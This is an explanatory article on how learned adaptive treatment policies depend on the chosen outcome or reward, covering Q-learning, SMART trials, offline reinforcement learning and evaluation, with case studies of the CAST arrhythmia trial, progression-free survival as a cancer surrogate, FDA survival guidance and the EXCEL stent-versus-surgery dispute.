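# Aligning adaptive treatment policies with patient values rather than proxy endpoints

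## How a treatment policy is learned and where its goal comes from

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's history to the next treatment. Doctors apply such rules informally when they raise a dose that has not worked or stop a drug that a patient cannot tolerate. Statisticians and computer scientists now learn the rules from data for conditions such as alcohol dependence, cancer and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). All of their methods need a numerical measure of how well each patient did. Researchers usually pick one that hospitals already record, such as survival to a fixed date or a laboratory value. Patients may care more about pain, or about whether they can still speak or work. A policy can therefore do well on the recorded measure and still recommend treatment that an informed patient would turn down.

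Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, illustrates the parts of a policy with a program for alcohol dependence. Patients start with either medication and light counselling or intensive behavioral therapy. Over the next two months, clinicians record heavy drinking and sort patients into responders and non-responders. Non-responders then switch to the other treatment or receive both, and responders get telephone monitoring with or without counselling. Each point where someone chooses a treatment is a stage. The history at a stage is everything known by then about the patient's condition before treatment, the treatments so far and the response to them. A policy for this program is a sequence of two rules, one per stage. Statisticians call such a sequence a dynamic treatment regime.

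Murphy scores each patient by the percentage of days abstinent over a year. The outcome is written $Y = u(\text{history}, \text{treatments})$, where $u$ is a summary function that the researchers fix in advance. Murphy takes $u$ as given in all the later mathematics. Someone who also subtracted days of nausea from the score could get a different best policy.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, the reward is the number that a learning method tries to maximize. It can be given once at the end or in parts along the way. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid doses, used +1 for survival and −1 for death. It also tested a version that added up to 0.1 at each step for a fall in the SOFA score (a 0 to 24 score of organ failure; higher is worse) and up to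 0.05 for a fall in high blood sugar. A four-point fall in SOFA from one step to the next was worth a twentieth of the difference between survival and death. A single score that combines several outcomes according to how much each matters is called a utility, and the share given to each outcome is its preference weight. The investigators kept the weights on SOFA and blood sugar small so that they would not override survival. That is a sensible technical reason, but a patient might have other reasons and choose different weights.

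### Working backwards from the last stage

A first treatment can look good for months and leave the patient with poor options afterwards. Q-learning handles this by solving the last decision first. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, set the method out for any number of stages; two are enough to see how it works. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the histories at the two stages, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the treatments, and $Y$ for the final outcome, with larger values better. The calculation begins with the second stage:

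$$Q_2(h_2,a_2)=E[\,Y \mid h_2,a_2\,]$$

This is the average outcome for patients with history $h_2$ who receive treatment $a_2$. The best second treatment is the one with the highest $Q_2$, and the outcome that it yields on average is

$$V_2(h_2)=\max_{a_2} Q_2(h_2,a_2).$$

Now the method steps back to the first stage. It replaces each patient's actual outcome with $V_2$, the outcome to expect if the second choice is the best one, and averages over the histories that a first treatment may lead to:

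$$Q_1(h_1,a_1)=E[\,V_2(H_2) \mid h_1,a_1\,]$$

Assuming the second decision will also be a good one, the best first treatment is the one with the highest $Q_1$.

In an invented example of these steps, drug A gives a patient 6 months at a quality of life of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. The patient then chooses between an intensive treatment (20 months at 0.6) and maintenance (16 months at 0.85). Drug B gives 6 months at 0.9, after which only maintenance is possible (15 months at 0.85). The total in quality-adjusted months is the sum of each period's length multiplied by its quality.

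| Policy | Months alive | Quality-adjusted months |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A, then intensive treatment | 6 + 20 = 26 | 4.2 + 12.0 = 16.2 |
| Drug A, then maintenance | 6 + 16 = 22 | 4.2 + 13.6 = 17.8 |
| Drug B, then maintenance | 6 + 15 = 21 | 5.4 + 12.75 = 18.15 |

Suppose first that $Y$ is months alive. At stage 2, a patient who took drug A would live 20 more months with the intensive treatment and 16 without it, so the patient takes it and $V_2$ is 26. After drug B there is no choice to make, and $V_2$ is 21. Drug A is therefore better at stage 1, by five months.

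With quality-adjusted months as $Y$, the same patient's expected outcome at stage 2 is 13.6 with maintenance and 12.0 without it, so the policy chooses maintenance. $V_2$ is then 17.8 after drug A and 18.15 after drug B, so the policy chooses drug B at stage 1. Changing $Y$ reversed both decisions, even though the drugs, the survival times and the patient's experience on each treatment stayed the same.

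The answer also depends on how bad the intensive treatment feels. Its 20 months equal the 13.6 quality-adjusted months of maintenance at a quality weight of 13.6/20 = 0.68. Above that weight, intensive treatment is again the better choice at stage 2. The first choice changes only above 0.6975, where drug A followed by intensive treatment overtakes drug B. For a patient whose weight is 0.69, drug B is the better start, but intensive treatment is the better next step if the patient is already on drug A. Quality weights come from questioning patients or the public, using methods discussed in the laryngeal cancer case, and are hardly precise to two decimal places.

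In practice researchers don't know the averages, so they estimate them by regression. Wang and Tom simulate 500 patients with one measurement before each of two treatment decisions. Their stage 2 regression estimates the effect of treatment as 479.88 − 1.54 times the second measurement, which gives the rule "treat if the measurement is below 312". They then compute $V_2$ for every patient and use it as the outcome in a stage 1 regression, which gives a second rule with a cutoff of 204. One of the patients they list had measurements of about 325 and 331 and received treatment both times, but would not have been treated at either stage under the estimated rules. The method is transparent, but it can miss the best policy if either regression has the wrong form. This is a real risk at stage 1 because taking a maximum puts a kink in $V_2$, which a straight-line model fits badly.

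### Randomizing at every stage

An ordinary clinical trial randomizes patients once. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that the rule connecting a sequence of treatments may have no evidence behind it, even when such trials provide good evidence for each treatment. Murphy explains why assembling a policy from the winners of separate trials can go wrong. For example, patients who respond to behavioral therapy may have learned how to use counselling, so telephone counselling helps them later, whereas responders to medication gain nothing from it over plain monitoring. A trial that followed both first treatments with plain monitoring would not show that advantage and could lead researchers to choose the wrong first treatment.

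A clinic can also learn about a patient from the failure of a first treatment, so the best second treatment can depend on the first even when the first doesn't change how anyone responds to the second. In Murphy's invented example, half of the patients lead well-structured lives and half lead chaotic ones, and the clinic doesn't know which. Medication fails in 30% of both groups, while behavioral therapy fails in 10% of the structured group and 50% of the chaotic one. After a failure, structured patients do better if they step up to combined treatment than if they switch treatments (abstinent on 30% of days against 20%), but chaotic patients do worse (10% against 15%). Most patients for whom behavioral therapy failed have chaotic lives, so on average they do better with a switch (15.8% against 13.3%). Patients for whom medication failed are an even mix of the two groups, and on average they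 do better with the step-up (20% against 17.5%).

Murphy's remedy is the sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART), which can randomize the same patients again at later stages. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* describes a SMART for cancer pain. Investigators randomized patients to one or five sessions of training in coping with pain. They counted patients whose pain score fell by 30% as responders, then randomized both responders and non-responders again between two follow-up options. Two first treatments, two options for responders and two for non-responders make eight policies. The 30% threshold is also a judgment, because a patient who was content with a 25% reduction would count as a non-responder.

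Q-learning requires two conditions. The first, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment on offer. The second, no unmeasured confounding, is that the choice of treatment does not depend on anything that affects the outcome and is missing from the patient's recorded history. Both conditions hold by design in a SMART, because investigators randomize treatment with probabilities they set. Researchers who use hospital records have to assume that both hold.

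The analysis still has to go stage by stage. *Adaptive Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence Interventions for Youth Living With HIV*, a SMART protocol, states that a single regression over both stages can give biased answers even when treatment is randomized, because of the kind of selection in Murphy's example. It instead specifies two regressions, starting with the second stage.

SMARTs remain uncommon, and finding the best policy is rarely their main aim. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* (Egesa, Bonnett and colleagues, 2025) found 80 up to June 2024, of which 35 were complete. The completed trials had a median of 360 participants, which leaves small groups once responders and non-responders are divided among several arms. The primary aim was to compare treatments at a single stage in 65 of the 80 trials, and to tailor a policy to individual patients in two.

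### Learning from hospital records

Records are far more plentiful than trials. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from them without trying new actions on patients. It extends the two-stage calculation to many steps:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\,E\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s$ is the patient's current state, which summarizes the history, and $a$ is the treatment. The value of giving $a$ now is the immediate reward $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the best value available from the next state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1.

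Taking the maximum estimate is unreliable where data are sparse. If doctors almost never gave a certain dose to patients in a certain state, the estimate for that dose is close to guesswork, and taking the maximum favors guesses that are too high. In a game or simulator, the program could try the dose, get a poor result and correct its estimate, but it can't do this when learning only from records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier sepsis study that penalized high SOFA scores in its reward. The learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. The records included many severely ill patients who had received aggressive treatment and still had high scores, but no comparable patients who had gone without it, so the algorithm had no examples of what happens when that treatment is withheld.

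Conservative Q-learning is a common defense against overvaluing treatments that the records support poorly. It lowers the estimated value of these treatments. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the resulting policy may still overvalue them.

Confounding is harder to fix because the data lack the information needed to correct for it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who acts partly on clinical intuition that is never recorded in the chart. If that intuition tracks how sick the patient is, the treatments that doctors reserve for the sickest patients will look worse than they are. Researchers can assume a limit on how strong such hidden influences might be and compute the range of results compatible with that limit. A narrow range supports the original estimate, but if the range is wide,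 hidden factors could account for the whole apparent benefit, and only further data would help.

Before trying a learned policy on patients, researchers want to know how it would perform. Estimating this from data that a different policy produced is off-policy evaluation. One approach reweights the patients in the records. Each patient's result gets the weight

$$\rho=\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

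which compares how likely the new policy would be to give that patient's treatments with how likely the doctors were to give them. Suppose the new policy would choose the recorded treatment with probability 0.9 at each of five steps, and doctors chose it with probability 0.3. The ratio is 3 at every step and the weight is 3 to the fifth power, or 243. A few such patients can decide the whole estimate.

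The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information as the weighted sample. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites an earlier sepsis evaluation with 2,531 intensive care admissions and an effective sample size of 3.33. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used data on 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of that number, or about 94. The further a policy departs from what doctors do, the fewer patients there are to evaluate it with, so the policies that could improve care the most are also the hardest to evaluate.

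The alternative is to estimate the new policy's value with a fitted model. In fitted Q-evaluation, researchers train a separate Q-function for this purpose, because the one that produced the policy tends to overestimate the policy's value. Rhee found that the learning algorithm's value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. This method uses data from every patient, but its estimates depend on the model and on the same assumption about confounding.

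### Choosing the outcome

Even a perfect evaluation only estimates how much reward a policy would collect. Most rewards are based on clinical trial endpoints, the outcomes used to judge treatments. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, defines a clinical outcome as one that describes how a person feels, functions or survives. Endpoints that measure these things directly are patient-relevant.

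A surrogate endpoint is used in place of such a measure because investigators expect it to predict that measure. Tumor shrinkage, for example, is used in place of longer survival. The glossary grades surrogates by the evidence for that prediction, as "candidate", "reasonably likely" or "validated", and a "reasonably likely" surrogate can be enough for accelerated approval of a drug. The prediction can fail badly, as it did with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. A surrogate used as a reward is a proxy, and an algorithm will optimize it as far as the available treatments allow.

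A composite endpoint counts whichever of several events happens first, such as death, stroke or heart attack. Trials use composites because they capture more events, so the trial needs fewer patients. But a composite gives each kind of event equal weight, a value judgment few patients would agree with. Composites can also mix outcomes that matter to patients with surrogates.

Patient-reported outcomes come directly from the patient, without interpretation by a clinician, and are the only source of information about pain or nausea. A policy also needs to account for how the patient would trade one outcome against another. A pain rating of 7 out of 10 records how bad the pain is, but not how many months of life the patient would give up to be rid of it. Learning this requires asking the patient structured questions, which is called preference elicitation.

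The choice among these endpoints comes before any learning, and reviewers of the field have begun to treat it as part of the evidence for a policy. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges that evidence in six rungs, each dependent on those below it: formulating the problem, checking whether the data can support the comparison, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study in real care, and monitoring after launch. Most published policies for acute care have reached only the early rungs, with retrospective estimates from one or two databases. The objective is set at the first rung, and Zhao wants studies to document who chose it and whose outcomes count. An objective of shortening length of stay, for instance, can reward sending patients home too early.

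Zhao also argues that studies should make sensitivity to the reward definition a primary analysis, where most treat it as a minor check. If small changes in the reward lead to qualitatively different policies, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* noted that the early sepsis studies had made different choices about the reward without testing them systematically. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments and found that results shifted with the evaluation metric and the formulation of the problem. Under some combinations of reward and evaluation method, a random policy beat the learned ones.

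Rhee's stroke study compared 14 reward designs for the choice of clot-preventing drugs, most of them based on patients' disability after three months. The standard design gave the learned policy a small lead over physicians of 0.0069 (p = 0.048), and a penalty for early worsening raised the lead to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predicted by the patient's condition at admission, the lead shrank to 0.0025, indistinguishable from zero. Subtracting a quantity fixed before treatment should lower the value of both policies equally and leave the true gap between them unchanged, so the shrinkage suggests that much of the original lead reflected how sick the patients were. The subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, up to about a quarter by Rhee's estimate. Even the largest of these three leads is only about 6% of the smallest difference in disability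 that clinicians regard as important.

Rhee's conclusion moved for statistical reasons. In the two-drug example it moves because people value different things, and the same kind of analysis applies. Let the utility be a mixture of months alive and quality-adjusted months, with preference weight $w$ on the second:

$$U=(1-w)\times\text{months alive}+w\times\text{quality-adjusted months}$$

The best policy is drug A followed by intensive treatment when $w$ is below 0.714, and drug B when $w$ is above 0.741. Between these values, it is drug A followed by maintenance, which is not the best policy for either goal alone. A study that fixed $w$ at 0.7 and reported one optimal policy would be correct, but its readers would not learn that a patient with a weight of 0.75 should start on a different drug.

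When combining outcomes requires a contested trade-off, Zhao recommends reporting a Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one outcome without doing worse on another. All three policies in the example are on it. Moving from intensive treatment to maintenance after drug A shortens life by 4 months but adds 1.6 quality-adjusted months. Moving from that policy to drug B shortens life by one more month and adds another 0.35 quality-adjusted months.

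## Drugs for irregular heartbeat: a better proxy and more deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack later have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers and often cause no symptoms. Patients who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested that expectation, the drugs suppressed the beats, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

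The expectation had some basis. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes a decade of research in which frequent extra beats predicted death regardless of how well the heart pumped. But nobody had shown that suppressing them helped. A pilot study of about 500 patients had tested only whether a large trial was feasible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also gave them to patients whose extra beats seemed benign. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other when the trial's results came out.

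### The trial

CAST began randomizing patients at 27 centers in June 1987, according to the trial record on Veeva, a clinical trials database. Patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Before randomizing each patient, the investigators tried the study drugs on them and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats subsided. This phase was itself a small treatment policy whose goal was to suppress the beats.

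By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase and 1,727 (75%) had responded well enough for the main trial, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). Each of the 1,727 then received either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. The trial compared encainide or flecainide with placebo in 1,455 of them, and a third drug, moricizine, with placebo in the other 272. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (Epstein, Bigger and colleagues, 1991) describes a separate substudy of patients whose beats were only partly suppressed.

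This design favored the drugs because the main comparison included only patients who had already responded to treatment and left out anyone who died while trying out a drug. Even so, by April 1989 the monitoring board had counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, after an average of 10 months, was as follows:

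| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% among patients given the drugs and 3.5% among those who were not, or about one additional death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused most of the additional deaths. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor treating a few dozen patients would have had little warning of the danger.

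Moricizine looked safer at first, and the investigators continued testing it in a second phase, CAST-II. They changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped this phase early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

A small causal diagram can account for the result:

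- damaged heart muscle → extra beats
- damaged heart muscle → sudden death
- drug → fewer extra beats
- drug → new dangerous rhythms → sudden death

Extra beats and sudden death go together in these patients because heart damage causes both. Doctors had assumed that extra beats also cause sudden death. CAST could not rule this out, but any benefit from suppressing the extra beats was smaller than the harm the drugs did in other ways. When the investigators published their final analysis, they still did not know exactly how the drugs caused harm. Maloney suggested that a drug could turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more likely to fibrillate when its blood supply fell.

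An invented example shows how strong the misleading correlation can be. Of 1,000 patients, half have large scars on the heart and half have small ones. Among those with large scars, 80% have frequent extra beats and 10% die within a year. Among those with small scars, the figures are 20% and 2%. Among patients with scars of the same size, the extra beats make no difference to the risk of death. But 42 of the 500 patients with frequent extra beats die (8.4%), against 18 of the 500 without them (3.6%). A drug that stopped the extra beats in everyone would not change the scars, so 60 patients would still die. If the drug also added three percentage points to everyone's risk of death, 90 would die.

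A learning method rewarded for suppressing extra beats would give everyone this drug. More data would not change its recommendation, because its estimate of the drug's effect on those beats would already be correct. Rewards based on blood pressure or laboratory values, as in septic shock, carry the same risk. A proxy can also undervalue a good treatment. Beta blockers improved survival in patients with extra beats after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing those beats, so a policy judged on suppression could fail to recommend beta blockers.

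A patient's response to a drug can also be misleading. In a later analysis of both phases of CAST, patients whose irregular beats were easy to suppress had 0.59 times the arrhythmic death risk of patients whose beats were hard to suppress, or 0.66 times after adjustment for age, heart function and other differences. Without a placebo group, a doctor who saw responders outlive non-responders could have concluded that the drugs were saving lives.

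### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989, the year the first two drugs were stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal criterion for a surrogate endpoint. A test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. To check this in data, researchers look for a surrogate that responds to treatment, predicts the outcome and satisfies

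$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$$

where $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction.

The invented drug fails this condition even without side effects. Untreated patients with few extra beats die at a rate of 3.6%, while treated patients, all of whom now have few extra beats, die at a rate of 6%. The check is harder with real data, because a trial may be too small to detect a remaining effect of treatment, and a surrogate that works for one drug can fail for another with different side effects.

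Researchers therefore also compare results across many trials. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* distinguishes patient-level from trial-level surrogacy. Patient-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the final outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the final outcome, and this is the main requirement for using the surrogate in place of the final outcome. Extra heartbeats predicted which patients were more likely to die, but suppressing the extra beats with a drug did not predict fewer deaths.

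Trial-level analyses usually express treatment effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.80 means that an event such as death occurs at a 20% lower rate under the new treatment. Each trial is one point on a graph, with its effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on survival on the other. The correlation $R$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate accounts for.

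### Progression-free survival in cancer

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or spreads beyond a set limit, usually measured on a scan, or the patient dies. This makes it partly a combined endpoint. Cancer trials often use it in place of overall survival, the time until death from any cause.

*Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* describes the trial-level association between the two as usually weak or moderate. Recent estimates vary by disease:

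- *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* found a correlation of 0.75, so effects on progression accounted for 56% of the variation in effects on survival.
- *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*, which covers cancers that have spread to only a few sites, found 0.80 across 18 trials (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). A trial needed a progression hazard ratio below about 0.79 before the model predicted longer survival.
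- *Breast cancer drugs* found a relationship between the two hazard ratios in trials behind FDA approvals, but no significant one between months gained without progression and months of life gained (p = 0.46).

*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the cutoffs used by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. The institute considers a surrogate reliable if the lower confidence limit of $R$ is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper limit is 0.70 or less. The leukemia and oligometastatic results both fall in the uncertain range between these cutoffs. Often there is no estimate to judge. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 British appraisals of cancer drugs and found a measured association with the final outcome for only six of 37 surrogates.

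A patient might still value slower progression if it meant feeling better for longer, but the evidence that it does is also weak. *Evaluating Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate Outcome for Health-Related Quality of Life* pooled 38 randomized trials with 13,979 patients and found no significant association between progression-free survival and quality of life. The slopes reported by 2 Minute Medicine were 0.12 for overall, −0.20 for physical and 0.78 for emotional quality of life. All three confidence intervals included zero, but the emotional one only just did (−0.05 to 1.60), so an emotional benefit remains possible.

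Overall survival does not solve this problem. *Analysis of phase III clinical trials in metastatic NSCLC* reviewed 81 lung cancer trials and found that quality of life improved in 26 of the 60 trials in which treatment delayed progression and 13 of the 30 in which it lengthened life, or 43% in each case. Rewarding a policy for survival instead of delayed progression would target something patients clearly value, but the policy would still need separate information about how they feel.

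Some treatments delay progression without lengthening life or improving its quality. According to *A scoping review of proton radiation therapy and mutant-isocitrate dehydrogenase-inhibitors*, bevacizumab did this in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, and it caused serious toxicity more often.

In the BELLINI trial, patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, received standard treatment plus either venetoclax or placebo. Venetoclax raised median progression-free survival from 11.5 to 22.4 months, but when the FDA warned doctors in March 2019, 41 of 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of 97 on placebo (11%). The gap narrowed with longer follow-up, until chance could explain it. The early result still shows why a large gain in progression-free survival does not establish that a drug is safe.

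### The case for surrogates

Waiting for survival results also has drawbacks. Tumors grow before patients die, so a trial that measures progression records its events sooner and needs fewer patients or less time. In slow-growing cancers, a survival trial may be impractical. Later treatments also complicate the comparison. If patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, the two groups' survival can converge even though the drug works.

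The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 to speed access to HIV drugs. It lets companies sell a drug on surrogate evidence while they run further trials. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients gained from it. According to ecancer, a cancer news site, 178,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, received cancer drugs early through this route between 2012 and 2020. They gained an estimated 76,000 years of life. A rule requiring proof of longer survival would have delayed this substantial benefit. But three drugs accounted for over two-thirds of the years gained, and only 45% of the patients received a drug that later proved to extend life.

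Fortune (2024) reported on a study of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. The FDA converted 63% to regular approval, although only 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit in follow-up. Surrogates are also common outside the accelerated program. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses based on surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

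### How the FDA wants trials to measure survival

In August 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), which recommends overall survival as the primary endpoint where feasible. Where it is not, the FDA recommends that every randomized cancer trial still collect survival data and plan in advance how to check for harm. It recommends this because some drugs had shrunk tumors or delayed progression but reduced survival, as their toxicity outweighed the benefit. The main analysis should count deaths from any cause, including those after a patient has switched to another treatment.

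One way to check for harm is to choose a hazard ratio that would represent an unacceptable increase in deaths, then see whether the confidence interval excludes it. The answer can depend on the cutoff chosen. In October, *Adjuvant Pembrolizumab Sustains DFS Benefit in Resected NSCLC* (Kret, 2026) reported the final results of a lung cancer trial. After surgery, patients on the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab went a median of 58.7 months without recurrence or death, compared with 43.3 months on placebo. The hazard ratio for overall survival was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.18, so the trial rules out harm if the cutoff is 1.2 but not if it is 1.1.

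The FDA leaves sponsors to justify the cutoff, and lists patient input among the things they should consider. Some patients might accept a small added risk of death for 15 more months without recurrence, while others would refuse. In a post republished in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, Bishal Gyawali, a cancer researcher at Queen's University, raised a more basic objection to treating survival as a safety endpoint rather than an efficacy endpoint. A safety endpoint is used to check that survival has not got worse, not to look for an improvement, so a drug could pass without helping anyone live longer. By contrast, companies and other commenters wanted more freedom in choosing endpoints, as Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival*.

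The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*. In January the agency had also proposed allowing accelerated approval of myeloma drugs based on complete response or on minimal residual disease, the traces of cancer that sensitive tests can find after treatment. Progression remains a common target. Ponce (2026), in *Primary-endpoint strategies in late-stage oncology*, analyzed active late-stage trials in November 2026 and found that industry-led trials were 17 percentage points more likely than non-commercial ones to use progression-free survival without overall survival as a primary endpoint, after adjusting for the mix of cancers.

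## The EXCEL heart trial: combining unequal events into one endpoint

Death, stroke and heart attack all matter directly to patients, so an endpoint built from them should avoid the main weakness of a surrogate. But it still combines three very different events into one number. The EXCEL trial, which compared stents with bypass surgery for a narrowed left main coronary artery, counted whichever of these events each patient had first. After three years, the two treatments looked about equally good. Under another definition of heart attack, the patients in the surgery group did better than those in the stent group.

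The left main artery supplies a large part of the heart muscle. When it narrows, a cardiologist can widen it with a stent, a mesh tube passed through a blood vessel, or a surgeon can graft a new route around the narrowing. Surgery is harder on the patient at first, but patients with stents more often need another procedure later.

### The trial and its results

Between 2010 and 2014, investigators randomized 1,905 patients to stents or surgery after a cardiologist and a surgeon had both considered them suitable for either treatment. Stone and co-investigators (2016) reported the three-year results. The trial was designed to show that stents were non-inferior, meaning not worse than surgery by more than a set margin, in this case 4.2 percentage points in the rate of death, stroke or heart attack. The trial's surgeons and cardiologists agreed on this margin partly because stents cause fewer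 complications around the procedure. In the trial, major complications within 30 days affected 8.1% of stent patients and 23.0% of surgical patients. By setting the margin, the doctors accepted on patients' behalf up to four more serious events per 100 patients in return for an easier recovery.

Stents passed narrowly. Their event rate was 0.7 points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 4.0. The investigators published five-year results in 2019.

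| Outcome | Stents, 3 years | Surgery, 3 years | Stents, 5 years | Surgery, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, stroke or heart attack | 15.4% | 14.7% | 22.0% | 19.2% |
| Death | 8.2% | 5.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Stroke | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Heart attack | 8.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The five-year difference in the composite was 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 6.5), and the investigators concluded that the treatments did not differ significantly. David Taggart, the surgeon who chaired the trial's surgical committee, withdrew as an author because he thought the paper played down the deaths. In *Response by David Taggart to the EXCEL Statement*, Taggart (2020) also objected that the investigators had tested for non-inferiority at three years but for superiority at five. Stents would have failed the five-year test under the three-year margin of 4.2 points, because the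 interval reaches 6.5.

The difference in deaths was 3.1 percentage points (0.2 to 6.1). In a public reply, the EXCEL leadership (2019) pointed out that death was one of about 35 secondary endpoints, that the trial was too small to settle whether death rates differed, and that most of the excess deaths came from cancers and infections years after the procedure. *PCI or CABG for Left Main Disease* (2019), a commentary published by the American College of Cardiology the month before the reply, warned that judgments about cause of death are open to bias when everyone knows which treatment the patient had. The reply and the warning are both fair, but a pooled analysis of four trials with 4,394 patients, including EXCEL, is better evidence than one trial. It showed no significant difference in five-year mortality, which suggests that chance explains at least part of the gap in EXCEL.

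### What counts as a heart attack

Any procedure on the heart damages some muscle, which releases proteins such as CK-MB and troponin into the blood. Investigators have to decide how large a rise counts as a heart attack. EXCEL's investigators chose a CK-MB level above 10 times the upper limit of normal, or above 5 times with supporting evidence from a scan or a heart tracing. They used the same rule for stents and surgery. The Third Universal Definition, the usual standard at the time, set a lower threshold after stents than after surgery and required supporting evidence in both cases.

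The investigators departed from the standard partly because a rule that requires evidence such as chest pain or a heart scan would miss more heart attacks in surgical patients. After surgery, incisions and painkillers make chest pain hard to interpret, and hospitals almost never scan the heart. Earlier studies had also linked only large CK-MB rises to later death. The surgeons objected that an operation involves more handling of the heart and raises enzyme levels even when nothing has gone wrong. The ACC commentary added that EXCEL had doubled the usual threshold for stents but left the one for surgery unchanged.

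The choice of definition determined which group had more heart attacks around the procedure. By EXCEL's definition, 34 stent patients (3.6%) and 56 surgical patients (6.1%) had one. By the universal definition, the numbers were 37 (4.0%) and 20 (2.2%).

The investigators had listed the universal definition as a secondary endpoint but left it out of both main papers because, they said, too few hospitals had measured troponin. The Hospitalist's *Is the tide turning on the ‘grubby’ affair of EXCEL* notes that the universal definition also allows CK-MB. In December 2019 the BBC reported leaked data showing more heart attacks with stents. The council of the European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery (EACTS) then voted unanimously to withdraw its support from the European recommendations on left main disease, according to Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL*. The council cited the heart attack data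 and the five-year survival results. The European Society of Cardiology, which had written the guidelines with EACTS, stood by the recommendations until October 2020, when it agreed to a review.

By then the investigators had published the missing analysis. The Hospitalist reports 141 composite events with stents and 102 with surgery under the universal definition. EXCEL's own definition had given 137 with stents and 135 with surgery at three years.

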